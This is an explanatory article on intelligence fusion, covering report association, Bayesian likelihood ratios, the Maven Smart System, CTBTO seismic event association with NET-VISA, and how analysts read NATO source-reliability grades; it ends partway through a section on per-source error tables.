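# Combining intelligence sources to decide what happened, and checking the result against ground truth

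## What these systems take in and what they produce

Intelligence fusion means combining reports from several sources into one estimate of what happened. Suppose three reports reach an army headquarters in one morning. A satellite image from 07:40 shows six long vehicles on a road north of a river. At 08:15 a listening post picks up a radio call in which a man says "the column" will reach the crossing by nine. At 08:50 somebody posts a photograph of trucks on social media with the caption "tanks heading for the bridge".

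The reports may describe one convoy, two, or none. Resolving the event means deciding which, and committing to an account of what happened, where, when and who was involved. One such account might be that six army trucks and no tanks crossed the bridge shortly before nine, and that the man on the radio was travelling with them. Other accounts fit the same reports. The vehicles in the image could belong to a haulage firm, the man could mean a different crossing, and the photograph could be two years old. Pinning all three reports to a map doesn't resolve the event, because it leaves open which account is right.

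Software now does much of this work. A decision-support system is software that gives people assessments or recommendations and leaves the decision to them.

### The kinds of source

A source is a sensor, person, publication or database that supplies reports. A report is one statement from one source about the world at a stated time. The main reason for combining sources is that they go wrong in different ways. Two sources with the same weakness will tend to make the same mistake.

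Imagery from satellites, aircraft and drones is good at showing where something was and when, but poor at showing what it means. A fuel lorry and a missile transporter can look much alike from above, armies put out decoys, and the roof of a building gives little sign of who works inside. Cloud blocks ordinary cameras. Radar can image through cloud, but its pictures are harder to read. Satellites also pass out of range, so they miss what the vehicles do in the next hour.

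Signals intelligence includes intercepted conversations and emissions such as radar pulses. It can reveal intentions, which photographs cannot. But a bearing on a transmitter may leave its position uncertain by several kilometres, and a phone may not be with its owner. Speakers use code words, make mistakes and sometimes lie to mislead eavesdroppers. A disciplined unit that stays off the radio leaves no radio traffic to intercept.

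Human reporting, from informants, patrols, prisoners and diplomats, can reveal what is inside a building or what people are planning. But people misremember, pass on hearsay as if they had seen it, and have motives such as money, a grudge or a wish to please. Their reports also tend to arrive late.

Open sources are those anyone can read or buy, such as news, public posts and commercial data. Their typical problem is copying. Forty accounts may share one photograph, and an analyst who treats them as forty witnesses is double counting, which means treating reports with a shared origin as independent. Old pictures also reappear with new captions, and the time of a post often differs from the time of the event.

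Stored records are the maps, registers and target files that an organisation already holds. An entry can be correct when it is made and become false years later without anyone changing it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that when a US missile struck a school in Minab, Iran, US intelligence maps still did not show that the school had long since stopped being part of a military base. Outdated entries are most dangerous in an authoritative database, which an organisation requires its other systems to treat as correct, because the error then spreads to all those systems.

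### Levels of fusion

In the mid-1980s the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a body that coordinated research across US military laboratories, set up a panel on data fusion. Engineers still use its model, with later additions, as a common vocabulary. It divides the work into levels, which the convoy can illustrate:

- Level 0, source preprocessing: software straightens the satellite image and turns the radio call into text.
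- Level 1, object assessment: there are six trucks, at this point on the road, moving south.
- Level 2, situation assessment: the trucks are travelling together, they belong to a supply unit, and the man on the radio is with them.
- Level 3, impact assessment: they will probably reach the garrison by noon, which could then hold out for another week.
- Level 4, process refinement: someone sends a drone to the bridge for a better look.
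- Level 5, user refinement: the display suits the duty officer who has to read it, and she can question or correct what is on it.
- Level 6, mission refinement: the whole effort fits the aims and limits of the operation.

Critics complain that the numbering implies a fixed order, and that the original version left too little room for the person in the loop. The first complaint is fair, because the drone at level 4 may well show that the count at level 1 was wrong. The levels are still useful for judging an answer, because a good record at counting trucks is weak evidence of accurate forecasts. A second look can confirm "six trucks", while "a supply unit" is an inference and "will reach the garrison by noon" is a forecast.

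All seven levels produce information or requests for more of it, and acting on the world is a further step. A program that ranks targets and waits for an officer to choose is making a recommendation, while an air-defence gun that fires at an incoming rocket without waiting for an operator is acting. A change of settings or orders can move the same software from recommending to acting without changing how it fuses data.

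### Odds and likelihood ratios

An estimate ought to come with a probability, and the arithmetic for updating one is short. It is easiest in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds = p / (1 − p), and going back, p = odds / (1 + odds)

A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4. The weight of a report is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false:

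likelihood ratio = P(report, if the claim is true) / P(report, if the claim is false)

Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the claim is that a military convoy crosses the bridge this morning, and that one does so on 20 mornings in 100. When a convoy crosses, somebody posts about army trucks 80% of the time. When none does, somebody still posts about them 20% of the time, because they mistook a haulage firm's trucks for army ones or reposted an old picture. The likelihood ratio of a post is 80/20, or 4. The odds of a convoy were 1 to 4 before the post, so they are 1 to 1 after it, which is a probability of 50%.

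Counting gives the same answer. Out of 100 mornings, people post on 16 of the 20 with a convoy and 16 of the 80 without one, so half of the posts are right. Readers who hear that people post on 80% of convoy mornings often confuse this with the chance that a post is true, which here is only 50%.

The starting odds matter as much as the report. On a back road where a convoy passes one morning in 50, the same post raises the odds from 1:49 to 4:49, a probability of about 7.5%. A morning without a post is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 20/80, or a quarter, which lowers the chance of a convoy at the bridge from 20% to about 6%.

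Each further report multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio. If a satellite image is nine times more probable with a convoy than without, it raises the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. This holds only if the image and the post are independent given whether there was a convoy. A news site's copy of the post has a likelihood ratio of 1 once the post has been counted, so it should not change the odds.

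The example assumed the figures of 80% and 20%. In practice, people have to work them out by checking on which past mornings a convoy really crossed. The record they use for this is called ground truth. It is the best available record of what happened, and people must obtain it independently of the system they are checking. Footage from a camera on the bridge would work, though cameras can fail too. The system's own archive would not work, because its past mistakes would count as correct answers.

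### Maven Smart System

The main current example is Maven Smart System, the US military's platform for fusing intelligence, planning strikes and, increasingly, managing logistics. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone video. Analysts were then watching screens for up to 16 hours a day, and "they get distracted, they miss things", as Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, put it in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). There were also too few of them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

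The platform now takes in far more than video. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed it from 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. The data include drone and satellite imagery, radar, signals intelligence and documents. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) adds troop records, logistics and supply-chain status. In May, Stanley told Congress that during the 2026 war with Iran his teams added new signals-intelligence sources and met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) counts this as a success, but it leaves very little time to learn how often a new source is wrong.

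In rough outline, Maven's computer-vision models put a yellow box around a likely object in a satellite or drone feed. A user checks the label and, with a few clicks, adds the object to a workflow as a detection. The software then proposes aircraft or other weapons for a strike and compares them on time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike, and watches the result in the same interface. Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

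Maven makes recommendations, and a person gives the orders. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official wondered whether the Pentagon would use Maven as a platform that shares information and comes up with targets for humans to review, or as a command-and-control platform that does the targeting itself. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which builds Maven, denies that AI picks the targets. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports his claim that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, or about 14 seconds per strike. Other people may have checked the targets beforehand, but at that rate the planner has no time to check them again.

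Responsibility for the system has changed hands. The Marine Corps describes it as government-owned and contractor-operated. Until this year the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery, shared it with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the agency's share of the work moved to that office, and told officials to make Maven a program of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. The office has since been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, following an executive order that requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". In late November Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven program (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). This is a practical problem for anyone trying to judge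 the system from outside, because the director is the official who should be able to answer for its errors.

More than 100,000 people use Maven Smart System, up from about 50,000 in January, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, who is quoted from a 22 September conference in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). All US combatant commands use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Stanley's statement in May gave a total of "over 50 thousand users" and, on the same page, a fourfold increase in users during the war. If there were already 50,000 users in January, both cannot be true unless the fourfold figure refers to some smaller group. Some people counted as users may only have an account, because the Marine Corps has been telling its units since 1 October to provide accounts to all authorised personnel.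 Training has had to catch up, and the U.S. Army ran its first week of instruction for trainers in February 2026.

The Pentagon's published information on performance is mostly about speed. Maven helped US forces hit 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that was supported by more than 2,000 staff. Neither figure measures how often the system labelled targets correctly, and public measurements of Maven's accuracy are much harder to find.

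Language models are the newest part. Computer vision finds and counts things, while a language model lets an analyst ask questions in ordinary English, work through uploaded documents, look for patterns over time in thousands of detections, and draft possible courses of action. An anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* credits language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Anthropic's Claude did this work from late 2024. Then Anthropic refused to drop its contract limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. By September 2026 Maven had moved off Claude, "months ago" according to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Sankar lists the replacements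 as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, plus open-weight ones, with users who build applications choosing among them. Maven therefore no longer has a single language model to test, and anything evaluators learned about Claude inside Maven would need checking again for each successor.

### Other systems

According to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*, NATO has bought its own version, MSS NATO, for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. Ukraine built Delta, a shared battlefield map that draws on drones, sensors and human observers.

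Civilian organizations also combine sources to decide what happened. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, in Vienna, combines readings from seismic, underwater-sound, infrasound and radionuclide stations to detect and locate possible nuclear explosions. Conflict-event datasets such as ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data) turn news stories and local reports into lists of battles, attacks and protests, each with a date, a place and the parties involved. Outsiders can examine both far more closely than they can examine Maven.

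### From report to decision

Whatever the system, the work runs in roughly this order:

1. A report comes in, with its source, time and place.
2. Analysts or software decide which earlier reports concern the same event or object. This step is called association.
3. They rate the source and, separately, the report.
4. They combine the reports into one estimate with a probability.
5. They look into contradictions, and either explain them or pass them on with the estimate.
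6. On past cases, evaluators compare the system's estimates with ground truth and score it, and the organisation approves it for use or does not.
7. For the case in hand, someone vets the intelligence and decides whether to act, or declines to answer and asks for more collection.

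## Deciding which reports describe the same event

At the bridge, association means deciding whether the satellite image, the radio call and the photograph are about the same convoy. A mistake here is hard to correct later, because likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the reports bear on the same claim. If reports of two different convoys are linked, the combined result will be unreliable even if the arithmetic is correct.

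### Common units

Analysts can compare two reports only when both describe place, time and identity in the same terms. A satellite image comes with coordinates, a listening post supplies a bearing, and a witness names a village. An analyst or a program turns each into a point on one map with an error around it. The error matters as much as the point. A village name might become the centre of the village plus or minus two kilometres, or three candidate points if three villages share the name.

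The analyst also has to convert times to a common standard, because one report may use local time and another UTC. If the objects are moving, the analyst must estimate how far they travelled between reports. Trucks that leave a known spot at 07:40 and drive at 20 to 40 km/h will have covered between 12 and 23 km by 08:15. Even if the image located them to within metres, their position is uncertain by several kilometres at the time of the radio call.

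To compare the kinds of objects that reports describe, analysts usually use a shared list of types in which "truck" and "tank" both fall under "vehicle". The "six long vehicles" in the image are then compatible with either, while "army trucks" and "tanks" conflict. Without a general category like "vehicle", a system has to record a guess, which will look like reported information to later readers.

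### The distance test

The next step removes pairs that can't belong together. Suppose two reports lie 6 km apart. One has a location error of 2 km along each axis of the map and the other 4 km, where the error is a standard deviation. The test divides the square of the separation by the sum of the squared errors:

squared distance = 6² / (2² + 4²) = 36 / 20 = 1.8

If both reports describe one event, and their errors are independent and follow the bell curve, this number exceeds 5.99, the 95% limit for two dimensions, only 5% of the time. Using that limit therefore rejects one true pair in twenty. At 1.8 the pair passes easily, since two reports of the same event would lie at least this far apart about 41% of the time. Where errors differ by direction, as with a bearing that is precise sideways but poor in range, a matrix version called the Mahalanobis distance serves the same purpose.

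Passing the test shows only that the two reports could describe the same event, not that they probably do. With these errors, any report within 10.9 km of the first one passes, which covers an area of about 376 km². In an empty desert that area may contain nothing else, but along a front line it may contain several other convoys.

The chance that the two reports match depends on how many other events could have prompted the second one. If f is the probability density of a 6 km separation between two reports of one event, and λ is the number of other events per km², then:

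P(same event) = f / (f + λ), where f = e^(−1.8/2) / (2π × 20) ≈ 0.0032 per km²

This assumes that each event in the area was equally likely to prompt the second report.

| Other events in the area | Expected number inside the 95% limit | Probability that the two reports match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 km² | 0.04 | 97% |
| 1 per 1,000 km² | 0.4 | 76% |
| 1 per 100 km² | 3.8 | 24% |

The squared distance is 1.8 in every row. A system that displays "match" based only on the distance test would nearly always be right in the first setting and usually wrong in the last.

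The test also favors imprecise sources. If the second report had an error of 20 km instead of 4, the squared distance would fall from 1.8 to 0.09, which looks like a better match. But the probability that both reports describe the same event would drop from 97% to 79% in the emptiest setting, because such an imprecise report could also fit many other events.

### Matching people, places and buildings

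Records of people and buildings contain names, dates and addresses, which need a different kind of comparison. Statisticians call this problem record linkage, and the standard method comes from Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter's 1969 work. For each field, it uses two probabilities: m, the chance that the field agrees when two records describe the same person or building, and u, the chance that it agrees when they don't. Agreement on a field has a likelihood ratio of m/u, and disagreement has a ratio of (1 − m)/(1 − u). The method multiplies these ratios, or adds their logarithms, to get a weight for the pair.

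Suppose an informant names a man, and an analyst looks for him in a register of 10,000 people that is known to include him. One entry has the same surname (m = 0.9, u = 0.01, so a ratio of 90) and the same year of birth (0.95 and 0.02, so 47.5), but a different home town (m = 0.7, u = 0.1, so 0.3/0.9, or a third). Multiplied together, these ratios show that this combination is 1,425 times more probable if the entry is the right man than if it is someone else. The odds on any one entry were 1 to 9,999 before the comparison, so the odds on this one are now about 1 to 7, a probability of 12%. The same evidence would give a lower probability in a longer register.

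The method has two thresholds. Software links pairs that score above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to a clerk. According to *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019), Fellegi and Sunter showed how to set the thresholds to control the rates of false matches and missed matches. No other rule with the same error rates leaves fewer pairs for clerks to review, according to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020). In practice, people choose the thresholds by reviewing pairs by hand or trying several values, and *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls the choice subjective.

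Methods that multiply a likelihood ratio for each field are usually weakest in assuming that, given whether two records match, the fields agree or disagree independently. Two buildings in one compound share an address and have nearly the same coordinates, so if the addresses agree, the coordinates almost certainly will too. Multiplying both ratios counts the same evidence twice, and a record of a clinic can get a high match weight with a record of the barracks next door. Brothers who share a surname, a village and a phone cause the same problem in a register of people.

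### Event mentions in text

Software has to extract the fields from written reports before it can compare them. Computational linguists use the term event coreference for deciding which mentions in text refer to the same event. A program finds the word that names an event, such as "shelling" or "attack", and identifies who was involved, where and when. It then scores how well pairs of mentions agree and groups the mentions into events.

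Suppose a news site reports on Tuesday evening that shells hit a market and killed three people, and on Wednesday another reports five dead in a market attack. The toll may have risen overnight, or there may have been two attacks. On Thursday a third site mentions "the latest strike on the town this week", which could be either or neither. If the program links every pair of reports that scores well enough, the vague Thursday story can put Tuesday's and Wednesday's in the same group even when those two conflict on the date. Requiring each new report to fit all the others in its group prevents this, but it also splits up reports of the same event more often. Some events also contain others. A three-day offensive includes the shelling of the market, so the two are neither the same event nor fully separate. The people who compile news-based datasets such as ACLED have to settle cases like these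 by rule.

### Choosing a joint assignment

Judging each pair separately causes contradictions. *Analysis of Linked Files* notes that the original Fellegi-Sunter method often links many records to one, and the statistician Matthew Jaro later added a step that enforces one-to-one matching. The same need arises on a map. Take two convoys under observation and two new reports, with these squared distances between them:

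| | Report 1 | Report 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy A | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Convoy B | 1.5 | 9.0 |

Matching the closest pair first assigns report 1 to convoy A. That leaves report 2 with convoy B, which is over the distance limit, so the software concludes that convoy B has vanished and a third convoy has appeared. Assigning report 2 to convoy A and report 1 to convoy B matches both reports, with a total distance of 3.5. Ten convoys and ten reports allow 3.6 million pairings, but standard algorithms find the best one without listing them all. They need a penalty for leaving a report unmatched, as a false alarm or a new event, or they will force a match on every report.

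Sometimes the best assignment of reports to convoys is only slightly better than the second best. One method, joint probabilistic data association, averages over the possible assignments, so each report updates the estimate for each convoy in proportion to the probability that the report belongs to it. This works well for a single object among false alarms, but when two convoys are on parallel roads, it can estimate that both are between the roads.

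Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps competing assignments of reports to objects instead of committing to one immediately. Suppose two convoys meet at a junction under cloud cover, and two convoys come out the other side. Either both went straight on (55%) or they swapped roads (45%). A program that commits at this point will attach everything known about the first convoy, including the intercepted call that identified it, to whichever departing convoy it picks. A tracker that keeps both hypotheses can update their probabilities when new evidence arrives. If a drone then films tanks on the northern road, and this is nine times as probable if the convoys swapped, the odds of a swap rise from 45:55 to 405:55, a probability of 88%.

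Ten ambiguous reports in a row, with two options each, produce 1,024 hypotheses, so the software has to drop the weak ones and may drop the true one. Most users see only the leading hypothesis, drawn as a single line that looks the same whether its probability is 55% or 99%. It would help anyone relying on a track to know how probable the second-best hypothesis was.

### Wrong merging and wrong splitting

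Wrongly merging reports of different events typically creates false corroboration. If the satellite image that raised the bridge estimate from 50% to 90% showed another convoy on another road, its likelihood ratio for the bridge was 1, and the estimate should have stayed at 50%. The 90% estimate looks better supported than the correct one because it draws on two different kinds of source. Checking that the sources are independent guards against double counting, but it won't catch a wrong merge, because the sources are independent.

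Wrongly splitting one event into several inflates counts. Three reports of the same six trucks become eighteen trucks. Each fragment also has less support than the whole event would, so a threshold may remove them all, even if the event was real and had three witnesses. Totals can hide both wrong merges and wrong splits, because merges lower the count and splits raise it. A system may report 100 events in a month that had 100, and still have half of them wrong.

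A stricter matching rule combines fewer reports of different events, but it separates more reports of the same event. The right balance depends on how harmful each error is, and it is hard to set without a large set of cases that somebody has checked.

### Nuclear-test monitoring

The best public set of that kind comes from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). Each of its seismic stations records the time, strength and usually the direction of arriving waves. Software in Vienna then decides which arrivals came from the same earthquake, mine blast or explosion, and issues automatic lists of events one, four and six hours after the signals arrive. Analysts correct the last list to produce a reviewed bulletin, rejecting false events, separating merged ones, joining split ones and adding events the software missed.

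False seismic events are mainly association errors. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021) defines a false event as a wrong grouping of detections from different sources, or of misidentified waves from one source. The detections themselves are usually physical signals. An event needs detections from at least three stations, but unrelated detections at three stations can fit the same event by chance. Suppose each of 45 stations records 100 stray detections a day, and a stray detection fits a proposed event if it falls in a ten-second window. For any one place and time, the chance that three or more stations record a fitting stray detection is about 1.6%, and the software tests thousands of places around the clock.

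Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, compared 587,407 events from the one-hour list between 2013 and 2023 with the analysts' bulletin. They counted an event as real if it had a unique counterpart in the bulletin within 5 degrees (about 550 km) and 60 seconds, with matching arrivals from at least two stations. By this criterion, 41.6% of the events were real.

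They also tested which evidence separates real events from false ones. How well the arrival times fitted the theory was almost no help. In a sample of 10,000 events, the fit was slightly better on average for false events than for real ones. That makes sense, because the software had already chosen arrivals whose times agreed. The distance test has a similar effect, since it removes the bad pairs and every remaining pair looks good.

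The stations that recorded nothing were much more informative. If an event was strong enough for three distant stations to pick up, a nearby station that recorded nothing is evidence against it. Cohen and colleagues trained a simple classifier and set it to keep 95% of the real events. Using depth, magnitude and the number of stations, it rejected 30% of the false ones. Adding the fit of arrival times and amplitudes raised this to 35%. When they also gave it scores for how plausible the pattern of detecting and silent stations was, it rejected 59%. They left out an event's location because a state planning a secret test could exploit a filter that was more likely to reject events in certain places.

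The older association program, Global Association, builds events from the stations that detected something and ignores those that didn't. NET-VISA, which the computer scientists Nimar Arora and Stuart Russell helped develop, takes a Bayesian approach. It looks for the set of events that best explains all the detections together, as well as the missing ones. The program proposes events, moves detections between them, shifts their locations, and deletes an event if the data are more probable without it. It scores each event with a likelihood ratio like the one used at the bridge, but covering every station.

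From July 2018 to July 2019, both programs ran on the same detections. Global Association found 70% of the events in the reviewed bulletin and NET-VISA found 86%, which cut the number of missed events by about half. This is roughly in line with *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017), which reported a 60% reduction. The gain on false events was small, with 53% of NET-VISA's events absent from the reviewed bulletin, compared with 56% of Global Association's.

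Counting every event absent from the final bulletin as false overstates the number of false events. The bulletin includes only events that meet fixed criteria, such as a minimum number of stations. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments*, found that the share of analyst-confirmed events left out of it rose from 4% in 2002 to 26% in 2022. Analysts also miss real events. When two analysts reviewed 116 extra events that NET-VISA had found in three days of already analyzed data, they accepted 42 as real.

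A subtler problem is that the analysts start from the automatic list. Bondár, Arora and Le Bras, in *NET-VISA*, considered the reviewed bulletin biased towards Global Association for this reason and used a US earthquake catalogue as their reference instead. NET-VISA also learns its probabilities from analyst-reviewed bulletins. Comparing it against the bulletin therefore puts it at a disadvantage in one respect and an advantage in another, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

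In the latest evaluation, *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues trained the program on about ten years of data, because experts had worried that its weekly retraining might fail and interrupt operations. Over eight weeks of events, the share of analyst-confirmed events that it found rose slightly, from 77.0% to 78.0%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 86%, because the reference was the analysts' fuller list, which includes events too small for the final bulletin. A combined error score fell from 0.233 to 0.228, but it weights a missed event about ten times as heavily as a false one, so it reveals little about false events.

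That weighting suits a system in which people check every event and a false one wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time. A system that fed a target list would need a very different weighting.

In 2025 the treaty organisation's technical working group approved this version of NET-VISA as the analysts' new starting point (CTBTO, 2026). *Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association* checked it against three reference bulletins and found it generally better than Global Association, though it missed some events that the older program found. The reviewed bulletin will now presumably be biased towards events that NET-VISA finds, which makes outside catalogues more important for the next evaluation.

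People also worried that a program that learns where earthquakes happen might overlook an explosion in a place where they are rare. For North Korea's 2013 test, the unlikely location reduced a score of over 800 by 12.7 points. The penalty would matter more for a test so small that only three or four stations detected it.

### When events crowd together

Association programs can report more false events when earthquakes occur close together in time, as aftershocks do. In *QuakeConsensus*, Liao and Lee (2026) compared five programs on detections from Taiwan whose source earthquakes they knew. One benchmark placed each of 28,129 earthquakes alone in a 20-minute window and added unrelated detections at shifted times. The other covered six days after the magnitude 7.4 Hualien earthquake of April 2024, with about 41 earthquakes every 20 minutes on the first day. With the unrelated detections added,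 5.3% to 10.2% of the programs' events were false in the first benchmark and 11.8% to 46.8% in the second. One program produced 1.7 events for every real earthquake.

Some methods also do worse in simulations when there are more events. In *Benchmarking seismic phase associators* (2025), going from 100 to 500 earthquakes cut one program's recall, the share of real events that it finds, from 82% to 60%, while another program still found 97%. Good results in quiet conditions therefore don't guarantee good results in busy ones, so it is worth checking whether a system's test data were as crowded as the place where people will use it.

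To reduce false events, Liao and Lee kept an event only if at least two of the five programs found it. This lowered the false share to 4.2% in the quiet benchmark and 11.5% in the aftershocks, the best result in both. In the quiet benchmark, 27% of events with exactly two votes were false, compared with 1% of those with all five. Requiring more votes made the overall balance worse because it removed real earthquakes faster than false ones. Voting worked well against events that a single program had built out of noise, since another program rarely built the same one. It didn't help when several programs had merged the same two aftershocks, because the merged event then had enough votes to be kept.

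## Rating sources and the reports they give

Once analysts have matched a report to an event, they have to decide how much weight to give the report. NATO forces usually start from a two-character grade, such as B2, which an intelligence officer attaches to the report before passing it on. The letter rates the source and the number rates the information.

### The NATO scale

British naval intelligence developed the scale during the Second World War, so people also call it the Admiralty Code. NATO and the US Army adopted it.

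| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

A source's letter depends on its past reporting. A source with no history gets an F, which doesn't necessarily mean it can't be trusted, according to the guidance reproduced in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021). Software that converts the letters to scores from 6 down to 1 therefore wrongly ranks an unknown source below one known to be unreliable.

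The number reflects how well a report fits everything else the officer knows. Officers are supposed to choose the letter and the number separately. An improbable story from a trusted informant gets A5, and a known liar's claim gets E1 if other sources confirm it.

The definitions rely heavily on the officer's judgment. A source rated B has given valid information "most of the time", but the definition includes no figure. Sources rated C and D have both "provided valid information in the past", and differ only in whether the officer's doubt about them is "significant".

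### How people read the grades

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains how they interpreted the grades. All were close to finishing a career course for intelligence officers. They imagined a report that the enemy would attack their camp, and estimated the probability of an attack for each combination of letter and number. Their average estimates were 96% for A1, 81% for B2, 60% for C3, 32% for D4 and 14% for E5.

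The captains largely agreed on the order of the grades, and the average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89. They disagreed about the percentages. When they saw only the words "fairly reliable", their answers ranged from 40% to 80%, a sixfold difference in odds. This probably understates the spread among ordinary users, since Samet had already dropped 12 officers whose answers were incoherent.

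The number mattered much more to the captains than the letter. Dropping two letters lowered the probability about as much as dropping one number. In another task, they chose 100 times between a report with the better letter and one with the better number. They picked the better number 72% of the time, and 78% when they repeated the task two weeks later.

Only 10 of the 37 answered as if the letter told them nothing about the number. The others expected a B source to come with a 2, a C source with a 3, and so on, and 24 admitted that they couldn't make the two judgments independently. Practice in the field looks similar. Samet cites work by Baker, McKendry and Mace, who studied an Army exercise in 1968 and found that fewer than half of the reports had ratings. Of the ratings officers gave, 87% were matching pairs such as A1 or C3, and 74% were B2, so the grades did little to distinguish among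 rated reports. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, two researchers who have studied the scale for Canada's defence department, suggested in 2019 that B2 is a comfortable choice because it sounds positive without sounding overconfident.

Training may not help much either. In a follow-up that Samet describes, officers on an intelligence course chose a different number from their instructors 49% of the time. A flow diagram of simple questions, meant to lead them to the right grade, did not improve their results.

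Samet thought the link between the two ratings was reasonable because, without other evidence, the best estimate of a report's accuracy is the reliability of its source. He proposed replacing both ratings with one probability that the report is true. This would fix the ambiguity, but a single number doesn't show how much of the estimate came from trust in the source. Analysts need that information if a source turns out to be a fabricator, so that they can find everything that relied on him. Samet did want organisations to go on keeping a reliability record for each source.

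Experiments have not yet settled whether conflicting grades make people less consistent. In 2023 Mandel, Irwin and two colleagues reported that 57 analysts who judged the same grades twice seemed less consistent when letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1. But the scoring rule tended to give small errors to judgments near 0 or 100, where judgments of A1 and E5 usually fall. Researchers then ran a larger test with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public, using a scoring rule without that tendency. Answers were most consistent for mild mismatches such as A3, and rescoring the 2023 data gave the same result.

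The 74 analysts also gave the letter and the number roughly equal weight when they judged accuracy, unlike Samet's captains, possibly because the captains were imagining a particular attack while the analysts saw only codes. When asked how trustworthy the information was, the analysts gave more weight to the letter, so the wording of a question can change how much each half of the grade counts. The members of the public answered much as the analysts did, though most had never seen the scale.

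### From a grade to a likelihood ratio

To combine a report with others, an analyst needs its likelihood ratio, which a grade doesn't supply. The captains read B2 as an 81% chance, or odds of 4.3 to 1. Those odds reflect both the report and what the officer believed beforehand. If he started from an even chance, the report multiplied his odds by 4.3. If he started from 20%, as at the bridge, it multiplied them by 17, and from 2%, as on the back road, by 209. Officers don't record their starting point, so no conversion table can recover the ratio.

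Grade 1 means that other sources have confirmed the report, so an analyst who converts it to a large likelihood ratio and then multiplies by those sources' ratios counts their corroboration twice. It is safer to base the ratio on the source's own record and account for corroboration when combining the sources.

That record needs two rates. Suppose an informant lives near the bridge, and evaluators compare a year of her messages with footage from a camera. She reported a convoy on 80% of the mornings when one crossed and on 10% of the mornings when none did, so her report of a convoy has a likelihood ratio of 80/10, or 8. If the chance of a convoy is 20% on an ordinary morning, her report raises it to 67%.

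Most organisations would keep a simpler statistic, the share of her reports that proved true. At the bridge this is also 67%, which falls between a B and a C by the captains' averages. If she moved to the back road, where a convoy passes one morning in 50, and watched just as carefully, in 1,000 mornings she would report 16 of the 20 convoys and raise 98 false alarms. Only 14% of her reports would be true, which would suggest an E, but her likelihood ratio would still be 8. The ratio stays the same from place to place as long as her two rates do, while the share of true reports also depends on how common the event is. To calculate the ratio, though, somebody must also record the mornings when she sends no report.

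Small records make the ratio very uncertain. Suppose the 80% and 10% came from 8 of 10 convoy mornings and 2 of 20 quiet ones. One false alarm fewer would have doubled the ratio to 16, and one more would have cut it to 5.3. With no false alarms the ratio would be infinite, which 20 mornings are too few to justify. A common remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. Then 8 out of 10 becomes 9 out of 12, none out of 20 becomes 1 out of 22, and the ratio is 16.5.

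### Why one number per source is too coarse

A source can be excellent at one thing and poor at another. Samet suggested keeping separate reliability ratings for different categories of information from the same source, and an error table takes this further. Each row is something that was really there under given conditions, and each column is what the source reported. Here is an invented one for a drone operator:

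| What was really there | Reported tanks | Reported trucks | Reported nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks, by day | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Trucks, by day | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Empty road, by day | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| Tanks, at night | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Trucks, at night | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty road, at night | 2% | 8% | 90% |

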